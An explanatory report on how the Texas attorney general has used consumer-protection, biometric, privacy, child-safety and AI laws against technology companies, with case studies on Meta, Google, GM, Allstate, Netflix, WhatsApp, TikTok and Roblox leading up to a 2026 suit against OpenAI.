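# Texas's enforcement against technology and AI companies before its 2026 suit against OpenAI

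## The attorney general's powers and the laws behind the cases

On October 23, 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state district court in Collin County. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the suit's two counts allege violations of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general law against deceptive business practices, and the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a children's online safety law. Paxton's office had already used both laws against other technology companies, in what Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) called a flurry of suits. Those earlier cases are the best evidence of how such a case proceeds and where it can fail.

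A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. Besides defending the state in court, the Texas office can bring civil suits in the state's name against businesses that break certain statutes. The court can issue an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) and impose money penalties payable to the state, but it cannot impose a prison sentence. The state can sue without an injured person as plaintiff. The office's Consumer Protection Division handles suits under the DTPA. It represents only the state, even when it asks a court to award money to particular people.

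### From demand to settlement

A case usually starts with a civil investigative demand, a formal order from the attorney general to hand over documents or sworn answers before any suit. All five laws behind the Texas technology cases are in the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, and the DTPA, in chapter 17, grants the broadest investigative powers. Under it, the division may demand documents from anyone it believes may hold material relevant to a possible violation. It may also require sworn written statements and question people under oath. The demand must name the statute at issue and the general subject of the inquiry, and describe the documents with reasonable specificity.

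A company can ask a district court to narrow a demand or set it aside, but only before the return date or within 20 days of service, whichever comes first. If the company refuses to comply, the division can seek a court order, and defying a final order is contempt. Hiding or destroying documents to avoid a demand is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in county jail, or both. The attorney general's office may not show documents a company produces to outsiders without the company's consent or a court order. It may use them in court, but needs the court's approval before presenting trade secrets there.

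Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes a recent example. On May 20, 2026, Paxton announced an investigation of Meta's AI glasses, which record audio and video through a camera in the frame, and served Meta with a demand. The stated purpose was to find out whether Meta misrepresents how much private data it uses, so the office had a legal theory of deception before it saw the documents.

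Before suing under the DTPA, the division must contact the company at least seven days ahead and describe the alleged conduct in general terms. Under the statute, the suit does not become moot if the company then stops the conduct. The division can skip the notice if it has good cause to believe that the company would evade service or destroy records, or that an emergency would cause irreparable harm in the meantime.

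The suit itself begins with a petition, the document that most other states call a complaint. The division needs "reason to believe" that someone has violated the Act, is violating it or is about to, and that a suit would serve the public interest. It can then ask for:

- a temporary restraining order, which is a short emergency injunction, or a longer temporary or permanent injunction, all without posting the bond that courts often require of private parties;
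- civil penalties for each violation;
- orders compensating identifiable people or restoring what the company took from them, with damages limited to those incurred from two years before the suit onward.

The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, sets the penalty within the statutory limit. The DTPA lists the factors to weigh: how serious the violation was, the company's history, the amount needed to deter a repeat, the economic effect on the company, whether it knew the conduct was illegal, and anything else that justice may require. Breaking an injunction carries a separate penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, capped at $50,000 in total. That is a trivial sum for a large technology company, so most of the financial risk under the DTPA comes from the penalties for the original conduct.

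DTPA cases against technology companies tend to settle before anyone litigates the penalties, according to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026), written by two lawyers whose firm defended Google against Texas. A settlement can take the form of an agreed judgment, which ends a suit on terms both sides accept, or an assurance of voluntary compliance, which can take the place of a suit. In an assurance, the company promises in writing to follow set terms, and a district court has to approve the document. The assurance does not count as an admission, and it may require the company to give back money. Consumers can still bring their own claims, and the division can reopen the matter at any time. If the company later breaks a term, the breach is prima facie proof that it violated the DTPA, which means the proof stands unless the company can rebut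 it.

### Five laws compared

The DTPA dates from 1973. The Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier (CUBI) law has been in the code since 2009. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) took effect in July 2024, the SCOPE Act in September 2024, and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) on January 1, 2026.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Whom it covers | Civil penalty | Period to cure | Who may enforce |
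|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPA | No false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade or commerce | Anyone whose trade directly or indirectly affects people in Texas | Up to $10,000 per violation; up to $250,000 more if the conduct aimed at the money or property of someone 65 or older | None; seven days' notice, with exceptions | Attorney general; district and county attorneys (injunctions); consumers (their own losses) |
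| CUBI | No capture of fingerprints, voiceprints, face geometry and the like without notice and consent; limits on sale and storage | Anyone capturing or holding them for a commercial purpose; exemptions for bank voiceprints, security uses and much AI development | Up to $25,000 per violation | None | Attorney general |
| SCOPE Act | Age registration, limits on minors' data, parental tools, protection from harmful content | Online services that pass a three-part test of social features | Up to $10,000 per violation, through the DTPA | None; the DTPA's notice rule | Attorney general; a parent, for a declaration or injunction only |
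| TDPSA | Rights to see, correct and delete data; consent for sensitive data; privacy notices | Most businesses, other than small ones, that serve Texans and process personal data | Up to $7,500 per violation | 30 days | Attorney general only |
| TRAIGA | No AI built or deployed for certain harmful purposes | Anyone doing business in Texas, serving its residents or developing or deploying AI there | $10,000–$12,000 if curable; $80,000–$200,000 if not; $2,000–$40,000 a day if it continues | 60 days | Attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions |

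The newer laws are more specific than the DTPA. The two that cover data and AI in general, the TDPSA and TRAIGA, also protect companies from suit if they fix the problem in time and document the fix in writing. The DTPA offers no such protection. George and Newman, in *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy, Technology*, call the DTPA the office's traditional "bread-and-butter" tool and expect the office to use it even where a more specific law applies.

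### What the state must show under the DTPA

Section 17.46(a) outlaws "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce. Section 17.46(b) lists 34 examples, many of them old-fashioned frauds such as turning back an odometer or pretending to go out of business. A few fit technology companies well. Subdivision 5 covers claims that a product has characteristics, uses or benefits it does not have, and subdivision 7 covers claims that it meets a standard or quality it does not meet. Under subdivision 24, a company breaks the law if it withholds known information to induce a purchase the buyer would not otherwise have made.

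This list is only illustrative for the state, but a consumer who sues over deception must show an act that is on it. Under section 17.50, the consumer must also have relied on the act to his or her detriment, and the act must have been a producing cause of economic loss or mental anguish. The plaintiff must meet the statute's definition of a "consumer", someone who seeks or acquires goods or services by purchase or lease, and must give 60 days' written notice before suing for damages. (Consumers have separate claims for broken warranties and unconscionable conduct, to which the list does not apply.) A consumer who wins recovers damages, up to three times the economic loss if the company acted knowingly, while the state collects penalties that do not depend on anyone's loss.

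The attorney general reads the difference broadly. According to Bracewell and Syed, the state claims the right to pursue a deceptive practice whether or not any consumer relied on it, was harmed by it or was even involved. They point to the state's petition against the hospital-software company Epic Systems, which is mainly about competition but includes a DTPA claim about Epic's dealings with hospitals and never mentions "consumers". In its petition against the gaming platform Roblox, the state wrote that it need not allege injuries to seek civil penalties. On that reading, an old blog post or an executive's interview can be a violation if the company's practice did not match it.

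The statute supports much of this. Reliance and damage appear in section 17.50, which covers consumer suits, but not in section 17.47, which covers suits by the state. It is less certain how far the general ban extends when no consumer is involved, and whether it applies to free online services, a question TikTok has been litigating. The Legislature also told courts to be guided, as far as possible, by the list of examples and by how the Federal Trade Commission and federal courts interpret the federal ban on deceptive practices. A defendant can use that instruction to argue for a narrower test than the wording of section 17.46(a) alone suggests.

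With narrow exceptions, the DTPA does not apply to claims for bodily injury or death, so a family suing over a death would need another legal basis. But when the state seeks penalties for what a company told the public, it can present the same death to a jury as evidence of how serious the deception was.

### Biometric and personal data

CUBI has the highest flat penalty of the four older laws and the simplest rule. For commercial purposes, a company may capture a person's fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan (of the iris or retina) or the geometry of their face or hand only after informing them and getting their consent. It may disclose the identifier only in a few situations, such as completing a payment the person requested, and generally must destroy it within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. Unlike a DTPA claim over the same product, a CUBI claim does not require the state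 to prove that the company lied.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which created TRAIGA and amended parts of CUBI and the TDPSA, changed the law for AI companies at the start of 2026. CUBI no longer covers the use of biometric identifiers in developing or training AI, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify specific individuals. A company that collects such data for training and later puts it to another commercial use can still face penalties. Companies also can no longer treat a photograph's presence on the internet as consent unless the person in it made it public. Because TRAIGA treats every CUBI violation as a violation of its own biometric section, the state may now have two penalty scales for the same capture, although it would have to wait out TRAIGA's cure period before seeking TRAIGA's penalties.

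The TDPSA, a general privacy law like those many states have passed, gives Texas residents the right to see, correct, delete and obtain portable copies of their personal data. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain automated profiling. Companies may collect only the data they reasonably need for the purposes they have disclosed. They need consent to process "sensitive" data, which includes health diagnoses, precise location and biometric data used for identification. For the sensitive data of children under 13, they must instead follow the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The law has no revenue threshold, but it exempts nonprofits, universities, health-care bodies under federal privacy rules and most of the financial sector.

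Before suing under the law, the attorney general must tell the company which specific provisions he thinks it has violated and give it 30 days to cure the violation. The company avoids a suit if it cures the violation, makes any internal policy changes needed to prevent a repeat, and sends a written statement that it has done so, with supporting documents. If the statement is false or the company later breaks it, the company can face the penalty of up to $7,500. The law therefore works best as a way to change a company's practices without a suit. When the conduct is over and cannot be undone, whether the company can avoid a suit depends largely on what counts as a cure.

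### Which services the SCOPE Act covers

Under section 509.002 as enacted, the SCOPE Act applies only to online services that connect people in a way that "allows users to socially interact with other users," let them create a public or semi-public profile, and let them create or post content that other users can view, for example on a message board, in a chat room or in a main feed. A separate duty to verify ages applies to any provider that knowingly publishes material more than a third of which is harmful to minors or obscene.

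Social networks easily meet this test. A chatbot is a harder case because its users mostly exchange messages with a machine, so the state would have to point to features that let users meet each other. The exemptions could also matter, including one for services that primarily give access to content "generated or selected by the digital service provider" and offer chat only as an incidental feature. Small businesses and services that provide only email or direct messaging are also exempt.

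Most duties in the Act protect a "known minor", defined as "a person that a digital service provider knows to be a minor". Providers mainly learn this through registration. A provider may not open an account for anyone who has not registered an age, and it must treat a person who registers an age under 18 as a known minor until after their 18th birthday. It must also treat a child as a known minor if a parent reports the child's age, successfully disputes the registered age or uses another parental power under the Act.

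A fifteen-year-old who enters a false birth year may therefore fall outside these protections, unless a parent steps in or the state can prove actual knowledge some other way. An earlier House draft of the Texas Legislature's *Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act* would have covered a provider that "wilfully disregards" a minor's age, but the enacted definition omits those words. The TDPSA, from the same legislative session, includes them in its definition of a "known child", but that term covers only children under 13. A company accused of ignoring obvious signs that a user is a minor can argue that the SCOPE Act's text doesn't cover such conduct, which gives the attorney general a reason to plead the DTPA as well.

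A provider may collect only the personal information about a known minor that it reasonably needs to provide the service, and may use that information only for the purpose it was collected for. It may not share or sell the information, collect the minor's precise location, show the minor targeted advertising or allow the minor to make purchases. A parent can relax these limits once the provider has verified the parent's identity and relationship to the child. The provider must also give verified parents tools to control privacy and account settings and to monitor and limit the child's time on the service. Section 509.053 also requires a strategy, including filtering technology, to keep known minors from content that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drug abuse or sexual exploitation. A federal court blocked enforcement of that requirement before the Act took effect.

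### The AI law and its intent requirement

TRAIGA's definition of an AI system, in chapter 551, covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions, which plainly includes chatbots. Section 552.052 forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm (including suicide), harm to others or crime. Other sections deal with unlawful discrimination, child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that simulate sexual conduct while imitating a child. Some, including a ban on social scoring, apply only to government bodies.

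Violations of these bans on private companies are hard to prove because most of the bans require intent, and two require that the forbidden purpose be the sole intent. Evidence that a product discouraged a user from seeking help, or that its maker knew of the danger and released it anyway, would not by itself show that the company intended the result. The Texas Legislature also required courts to presume, until the state proves otherwise, that a company used reasonable care. A company is not liable because someone else used its system in a forbidden way, or for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. An internal review can also protect a company that substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

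TRAIGA's procedures also slow the state down. The law makes the attorney general's power to issue a civil investigative demand depend on a consumer complaint through the office's website. The office can then request information about training data, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards, though in several cases only a "high-level description". After finding a violation, it must give notice and wait 60 days, with no exception for emergencies or for violations that cannot be cured. TRAIGA's top penalty of $200,000 is the largest per violation in the five laws, but the state must complete these steps before it can obtain it. The OpenAI suit does not include a TRAIGA count.

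### The privacy and technology team

On June 4, 2024, less than four weeks before the TDPSA took effect, Paxton announced a team within the Consumer Protection Division to enforce the state's privacy laws. The team was expected to be among the largest of its kind in the country, according to the announcement, which The Katy News ran as *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Data Privacy and Security Initiative*. The Legislature had given "millions of dollars" for enforcing the TDPSA, according to State AG Report's *Texas AG Gearing Up for “Aggressive” Enforcement*. George and Newman report that the team had more than ten lawyers by early 2025.

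Its remit covered more than the new privacy act. The Record's *Privacy abuses will meet ‘full force of the law’* lists state laws on identity theft, data brokers, biometric information and consumer protection, and federal laws on children's privacy and health information. The plan included AI from the start. In a statement that The Texas Tribune (2024) quoted, Paxton listed companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" among the risks the office took seriously.

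The office had enforced privacy laws before. It sued over unsolicited faxes around 2000, and in 2007 Texas was among the first states to enforce the federal children's privacy law. The team gave the office more lawyers and a steadier supply of leads. A complaint portal opened in July 2024, and the office counted more than 2,000 privacy complaints in about a year. George and Newman report that hundreds arrived in the TDPSA's first two months and that the office quickly opened notice-and-cure talks with many companies.

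Those talks follow the patient process set out in the TDPSA, but the office has moved faster in other cases. Its leaders have described a "litigation first" strategy. They prefer to file a public suit and gather evidence through discovery, the exchange of evidence after filing, rather than rely on largely private investigative demands. The office has also started announcing investigations in press releases before alleging anything in court. Under the DTPA's notice rule, a company facing this strategy may have only a week between the division's first call and the lawsuit.

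## How Texas framed its privacy suits against Meta, Google and others

The DTPA forbids deception, but it does not forbid a company to record where its users go or how they drive. To use it against a data practice, the attorney general has to show that the company's conduct differed from what it told people, or that it kept something from them. His office builds each case in much the same way. It collects assurances from web pages, settings screens, privacy policies and executives' remarks, compares them with evidence of what the company did with the data, and alleges that the discrepancy violates the act.

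The office added a DTPA claim even in its two large biometric cases, where CUBI already let it sue without proving a false statement. The table lists the laws involved in each matter and its last reported stage, drawn from George and Newman, Bracewell and Syed and Crowell & Moring.

| Matter | Began | Laws | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: location and private browsing | January 2022 | DTPA | Settled, May 2025 |
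| Meta: face recognition | February 2022 | CUBI, DTPA | Settled, July 2024 |
| Google: face and voice data | October 2022 | CUBI, DTPA | Settled, May 2025 |
| General Motors and OnStar: driving data | August 2024 | DTPA | In litigation, March 2025 |
| Allstate: driving data | January 2025 | TDPSA, data broker law | In litigation, March 2025 |
| Netflix: viewers' data and platform design | May 11, 2026 | DTPA | Newly filed, May 2026 |
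| Meta: AI glasses | May 20, 2026 | None pleaded; demand concerns deception | Under investigation, May 2026 |
| Meta and WhatsApp: access to messages | May 21, 2026 | DTPA | Newly filed, May 2026 |

Any of these matters still open when Paxton leaves office will pass to his successor, Nathan Johnson. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reported that Johnson intended to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and had signaled that he would not continue some of the more controversial ones.

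### Face recognition at Meta

In December 2010 Facebook, as Meta was then called, began introducing Tag Suggestions in the United States. Users could already "tag" a photo with the names of the people in it. The new feature used software to find the faces in an uploaded photo, map the features of each and compare that map with others in a database. If the software found a match, Facebook suggested a name. Each time the user accepted or corrected a suggestion, the software got a little better at recognizing faces. It scanned every face in the photo, including those of people who had no Facebook account.

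The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's First Amended Petition* against Meta, filed in May 2022, alleged that the company had known about the Texas biometric law from the start. According to the state, Facebook at first left Texas out because of that law, then included Texans by June 2011 after deciding that the benefits outweighed the legal risk. If true, this would make it hard for Meta to claim an honest mistake and could also increase a DTPA penalty.

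Texas said that Facebook had broken CUBI by capturing face geometry without notice and consent, disclosing it to others and failing to destroy it in time. The state alleged that Facebook never told users it was capturing their biometric data and avoided the word "biometric" because it would "scare people off". Texas took that phrase from the plaintiffs' brief in an earlier lawsuit over the same feature under an Illinois law, so it is an opponent's account of Facebook's reasoning. Facebook settled that lawsuit for $650 million.

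Another quotation from the same litigation was more damaging because it came from Facebook itself, which had told the court that it would be "impossible" to notify anyone or get their consent before running their face through the system. This defense has some force, because the software has to examine a face before it can identify the person, and a court might doubt that the Legislature meant to ban the technology outright. But to Texas, the statement was close to an admission that people without accounts had never consented.

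The other two CUBI claims were less substantial. Texas alleged the disclosures to third parties only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet document. On destruction, it argued that keeping unlawfully captured data for any length of time was too long, so this claim depended on the consent claim.

The state added a fourth claim under the DTPA. *Texas AG sues Meta over biometric data collection and use* (Clifford Chance, 2022) describes it as a claim that Meta misled Texans about how it collected and used their biometric data. For Facebook, the state's argument was mostly that the company had promoted Tag Suggestions as a convenience without disclosing that the feature captured face geometry and trained its recognition software. For Instagram, which Meta also owns, Texas cited a data policy that told users that if the company introduced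 face recognition there, "we will let you know first". The state alleged that Facebook had been running Instagram photos through its face-recognition software since July 2014.

Texas had good reason to plead both laws. This was the first suit under CUBI, so no earlier case showed how a court would read it. If a judge had decided that the software's face maps were not "records of face geometry", the state could still have argued that Meta misled people about them. The DTPA claim was harder to make for people without Facebook accounts, who had never read Facebook's policies or used its service. Meta asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on that part of the claim, and the judge refused, as MLex reported in *Meta must face Texas AG's deceptive trade claim over non-users' data*. The ruling let the claim go forward but did not establish that Meta had deceived anyone.

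When Texas sued, Meta told NPR that the claims were without merit, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2022). It had already shut down the feature, Tag Suggestions, in late 2021. George and Newman write that the company defended the case vigorously for more than two years, then settled for $1.4 billion while denying any wrongdoing. The 2026 exemption for AI development would probably not have protected Tag Suggestions, because the feature existed to identify particular people.

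### Location History and Incognito mode

The case over Google's location tracking is the clearest example of the method, because much of it rested on one sentence. For years, Google told Android users on a web page that they could turn off a setting called Location History, and that "With Location History off, the places you go are no longer stored." The Texas Attorney General alleged in the *Plaintiff's First Amended Petition* (2022) that this was false.

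Google had a second setting, Web & App Activity, which stored users' locations when they ran a search, opened Maps or used certain other Google products. Someone who had turned off Location History and then searched for a cookie recipe would still leave a record of where they were. Google turned this setting on by default for every account. According to Texas, the company did not mention it to people opening an account until 2018, and users could not find it among the location settings on their Android phones until about 2019. Google could also estimate a device's location from its internet address, through a service that users could not disable.

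The state had two kinds of evidence that Google still recorded users' locations after they opted out. The first was a test that the Associated Press published in August 2018, in which Google recorded almost two dozen precise, time-stamped positions from a single phone in eight hours, with Location History off and Web & App Activity on. The second was Google's internal material, much of which the state blacked out in its public filing. An employee called the arrangement "[d]efinitely confusing from a user point of view". A 2014 presentation described a hypothetical user who had opted out and asked, "how does Google know my location? I thought I said no!"

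The claim about private browsing was harder to make. Google told users on the opening screen of Chrome's Incognito mode that "other people who use this device won't see your activity". It warned them that their activity might still be visible to the websites they visited, their employer or school, and their internet provider, but it did not list itself. Texas alleged that reasonable users would conclude that Google could not see their activity either, especially as Google told them elsewhere that they controlled what they shared with it. In a 2019 article, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described Incognito as a feature that "lets you browse the web without linking any activity to you".

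Texas contrasted these statements with the tools Google supplies to other websites for measuring traffic and selling advertisements. When a person visits a site that uses them, the site's code makes the browser send a separate message to Google, even in Incognito mode. Texas also relied on a test by Douglas Schmidt, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University. Schmidt opened a fresh private session, visited a site that used Google's advertising network, then signed in to Gmail. Texas argued that the results showed Google could connect the earlier, anonymous browsing to the named account.

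That test addressed whether Google could make the connection, but not whether it did so for ordinary users, and the state alleged parts of its account only on information and belief. The Incognito screen also never promised that Google would collect nothing, so the state had to rely on the feature's name, Google's absence from the list and the broader promises of control. Google could argue that the warning about "websites you visit" covered the tools those websites choose to install. The sentence about Location History left much less room for such an argument.

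In its formal claim, Texas alleged that this conduct violated several subdivisions of the DTPA's list. Under subdivision 5, which covers characteristics or benefits a product does not have, the state listed 15 things that Google had falsely represented, directly or by implication. Under subdivision 24, which covers withheld information, it listed 11 facts that Google had failed to disclose. It also alleged under subdivision 12 that Google had claimed an agreement gave users rights that it did not give. Many of the entries describe the same conduct, once as a false statement and once as an omission. For example, Texas listed Google's representation that turning off Location History would stop it from keeping location data, and also its failure to disclose that it went on keeping the data.

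Pleading the same conduct twice protects the state if a jury finds a statement was literally true but left out too much. The internal remarks matter most to the claim under subdivision 24, which depends on what Google knew.

### Google's face and voice data

Nine months after the location suit, Texas sued Google again, this time under CUBI as well as the DTPA. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans' biometric data* (2022), the state alleged that Google Photos stored the facial geometry of anyone who appeared in an uploaded picture, including people in the background who might not know the picture existed. Texas said Google neither informed these people nor obtained their consent. The suit also covered voiceprints.

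The Google case centered on missing consent, with a deception claim added, as in the Meta suit. Bracewell and Syed quote a 2023 version of the petition in which the state accused Google of misrepresenting how it captured and used the biometric data of users and non-users.

Google called the case "another breathless lawsuit" and said that the attorney general had mischaracterized its products. In a statement quoted in Android Central's *Google sued for allegedly violating Texas privacy law over biometric data collection*, the company said that Google Photos groups similar faces to help people find old pictures, and that only the account holder sees the groups. It said that users can easily turn the feature off and that Google does not use the photos for advertising. It also said that Voice Match and Face Match, which let a home device recognize the people using it, are off by default.

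This defense is stronger against the deception claim than against the CUBI claim. A user who turns on Face Match has some idea of what it does, which makes it harder to argue that Google misled them. But an option to turn a feature off is not the prior consent that CUBI requires, and a bystander in someone else's photo has no settings to change. These questions never went to trial because Google settled this case and the location case together for $1.375 billion.

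### Driving data at General Motors and Allstate

The next group of cases began in June 2024, when Paxton announced that his office was investigating car makers under the DTPA. He cited reports that they had secretly collected data from vehicles and sold it to insurers and others (Haynes Boone, *Texas AG's Settlement of Facial Recognition Suit Is One More Signal*). Two months later the state sued General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar, which provides connected services in GM cars.

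According to George and Newman's summary of the allegations, GM recorded when each drive started and ended, how far and how fast the car went, and whether the driver wore a seatbelt. It then sold the data, and at least two of the buyers used it to calculate "Driving Scores", which they sold to insurance companies. Insurers could use the scores in underwriting, which is deciding whom to insure and at what price. Texas alleged that GM used deceptive practices to enroll customers in the data collection and, above all, never disclosed that it would sell their data. GM denied wrongdoing.

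The January 2025 suit against Allstate concerned the same kind of data but relied on different laws. Texas alleged that the insurer and its affiliates disregarded consent when they supplied ready-made code to the developers of other companies' phone apps. Once someone installed such an app, the state said, the code collected the phone's location, speed and movements and sent them to Allstate for use in underwriting. Texas sued under the TDPSA and the state's data broker law, which requires companies that trade in personal data to register with the state and keep the data secure. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Leads Nation in Protecting Americans' Data Privacy* describes the suit as the first in the nation under a comprehensive state privacy law. Allstate contested the allegations.

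The facts help explain which laws Texas used against each company. GM had signed up its own customers, so Texas could examine what the company had told them. The people whose phones sent data to Allstate were using another company's app and may never have seen any statement from Allstate about it. Texas therefore had few or no assurances to challenge, and a statute that requires notice and consent was a better fit. The TDPSA had also been in force for only about six weeks when Texas sued GM, so it would have been of little use against older sales of data.

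### Netflix, WhatsApp and Meta's AI glasses

In May 2026 the office took on three more privacy matters within ten days. Paxton was then running for the US Senate and counting on his suits against technology companies to help him win, according to *Big Tech finds a foe in Texas' robust consumer protection laws* (Cobler, 2026).

The Netflix suit went furthest beyond comparing what a company said with what it did. According to Crowell & Moring, Texas accused Netflix of spying on children and other viewers by collecting their data without consent, and of designing its service to addict them. The state pointed to "dark patterns", which it defined as subtle features meant to steer users into doing what Netflix wants. The only statute Crowell & Moring mention is the DTPA, which has no general consent rule for data and no ban on addictive design. To win under the DTPA alone, Texas would have to persuade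 a court that hidden collection and manipulative design are themselves misleading.

In the WhatsApp suit, Texas returned to its usual approach of challenging a company's explicit assurance. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, a method in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys needed to read a message. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026) quoted WhatsApp's website and its page in Apple's App Store, which promise that "not even WhatsApp" can read messages. It also quoted sworn testimony to the US Senate in 2018 by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg: "we do not see any of the content in WhatsApp, it's fully encrypted". Texas alleged that all of this was false and that Meta could read virtually every message.

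WhatsApp discloses some exceptions. For instance, if a user reports someone for abuse, the company receives up to five of that person's most recent messages. Texas addressed each exception in turn, arguing that a user would not learn from any of them that Meta had general access. This was sensible, since Meta could otherwise have said that it had already disclosed whatever access its moderators had.

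Texas has weaker evidence that Meta can read WhatsApp messages than it had in the location case. The evidence comes mainly from a special agent in the US Commerce Department, who looked into claims by others and concluded that Meta stores the messages unencrypted and can view them. The agent also described a permissions system that gave some employees and contractors, including workers in India, access. Texas took this from press reports, chiefly an April 2026 Bloomberg article whose headline reported that the US government had ended the investigation. The state did not explain how Meta would get around the encryption. It noted that WhatsApp keeps its source code private, so outsiders cannot check it for a hidden way in, whereas the rival app Signal publishes its code.

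Texas also spent several pages on Meta's past, including a $5 billion federal penalty in 2019 and a series of fines in Europe. This history doesn't prove that anyone can read WhatsApp messages, but it could affect the size of a DTPA penalty, because a company's history is a factor in setting one.

Meta denied the claim and said that WhatsApp cannot access people's messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026). Engineers can answer this question of fact once the state gets access to the code and internal records. If Meta's denial is accurate, little remains of the WhatsApp suit. In the Google location case, by contrast, the two sides could agree on how the settings worked and still argue about whether the wording misled anyone. Meta settled with Texas for $1 billion in August 2026, but the terms described in Klibanoff's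 *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026) cover age checks and time limits for teenagers, not encryption.

Texas used the same method in its inquiry into Meta's AI glasses, before any suit. Meta describes the glasses as "designed for privacy", but according to Crowell & Moring, Texas suspects that a subcontractor in Kenya can see users' private material. "Designed for privacy" is much vaguer than a promise that places "are no longer stored", and Meta could argue that it describes an aim and makes no factual claim. Bracewell and Syed warn companies not to rely on that distinction, because they think even a statement meant to express a company's priorities could lead to liability under the state's reading of the DTPA.

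### When each law works better

CUBI is easier for the state to use than the DTPA in a case about faces or voices, because the state need not show what an ordinary user would have understood from a settings page. That question took up dozens of pages in the Google location petition. CUBI's maximum penalty per violation is also two and a half times the usual DTPA maximum. But CUBI covers only certain identifiers, so the state could not have used it for claims about Location History, driving records or WhatsApp messages.

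The TDPSA covers far more kinds of data and, as the Allstate suit shows, can be used against a company that has told people nothing. But it carries a lower penalty, includes a cure period, and does not apply to conduct that ended before July 2024, which excludes most of what Texas alleged about Google's location settings.

The DTPA has none of these limits. It applies to any kind of data and to statements made long before the newer laws existed, and the state reads it as requiring no proof of injury. The state can also easily add a DTPA claim to another claim, so the defendant has to answer both over one product. The law's main weakness is that it depends heavily on what the company said. A business that makes emphatic promises, as WhatsApp does, gives the state more statements to challenge than one that collects the same data and says little. The state can still plead an omission, but then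 it has to prove what the company knew and why it kept quiet.

This dependence on deception also limits what a DTPA suit can achieve, because a company can often end the deception by correcting its statement without changing its practice. Google, for example, could have told users about Web & App Activity and kept storing their locations. In the WhatsApp suit, Texas is going beyond a correction and seeking an injunction that would bar Meta from reading any Texan's messages without that person's consent. CUBI already imposes a similar rule for faces and voices.

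## How Texas framed its child-safety suits against TikTok, Roblox, Snap and Discord

In the privacy cases, Texas compared a company's assurances with what the company did with people's data. The child-safety cases are less direct, because much of the danger to children on a social platform comes from other users, such as a stranger who sends a message or a dealer who posts a price list. The DTPA does not make a platform liable for what those users do, and another obstacle is Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims over content supplied by others. Texas therefore needed to identify wrongdoing by the company itself. It tried several approaches between October 2024 and May 2026, beginning with the duties a platform owes to parents.

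### TikTok and the parent's permission

Texas first sued TikTok on October 3, 2024, about a month after most of the SCOPE Act took effect, and based the suit on that law alone. The state therefore had to show only that TikTok had violated the Act, not that it had lied to anyone.

According to *Texas AG Brings SCOPE Act Enforcement Action Against TikTok*, Texas alleged that TikTok unlawfully shared, disclosed and sold known minors' personal information, gave parents no commercially reasonable way to verify their identity, and failed to provide the parental tools the SCOPE Act requires.

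If Texas proves that a company had no way to verify parents, it has also proved most of its claim about data sharing, because only a verified parent can permit a company to share a known minor's information. Without verification, nobody can have given permission, so every disclosure of a known minor's data is a violation.

The third breach concerns what a verified parent can do. An app that gives parents a good deal of information about their child's activity can still violate the Act if it leaves control of the privacy and account settings to the child.

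TikTok denied the accusations within hours, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton sues TikTok for violating new Texas social media law* (2024). The suit could cover only conduct since September 2024 that involved users TikTok knew were minors.

In January 2025 Texas sued TikTok again, this time under the DTPA, over statements that the app was safe for minors. The second suit could cover statements made before the SCOPE Act existed. It could also cover children who had entered a false birth year, since a false assurance can mislead a parent whatever the child typed at registration. However, Texas had to identify particular statements and show that they were misleading. It also faced TikTok's argument that the DTPA does not apply to a free service.

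### Roblox's safety claims

Texas announced its suit against Roblox on November 6, 2025. Roblox hosts games built by its users, and many of the players are children. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Ken Paxton sues Roblox* (2025), Paxton said the company markets itself as a "safe digital space for children" but has become "a breeding ground for predators".

Texas built its deception case on old blog posts, interviews and safety slogans. These are weaker evidence than Google's sentence about Location History, which a single test on a phone could contradict. No single fact shows that a platform with millions of users is not "safe". Texas has to persuade a jury that parents would understand the word as a claim about how likely their child is to meet a predator, or about how well the company's protections work. It then has to show that the claim was false.

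The age of the statements also makes Texas's case harder, because Roblox has changed its protections over the years. Engadget's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Roblox over alleged child safety lapses* notes, for example, that the company stopped users under 13 from playing or searching for unrated games. Texas would need to compare each blog post or other statement with conditions on the platform when Roblox made it. A statement that was false when made can still support a penalty, but one that was true then and later became outdated may not, unless the company kept repeating it.

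Three months later, in its petition against Snap, Texas repeated its claim from the Roblox petition that the state need not allege any injury. It cited a Texas appeals court's 2013 decision in *Holzman v. State* and a federal court's 2024 ruling in the state's case against the developer Colony Ridge. In a footnote, the state explained that it still described injuries at length because harm can affect the size of the penalty.

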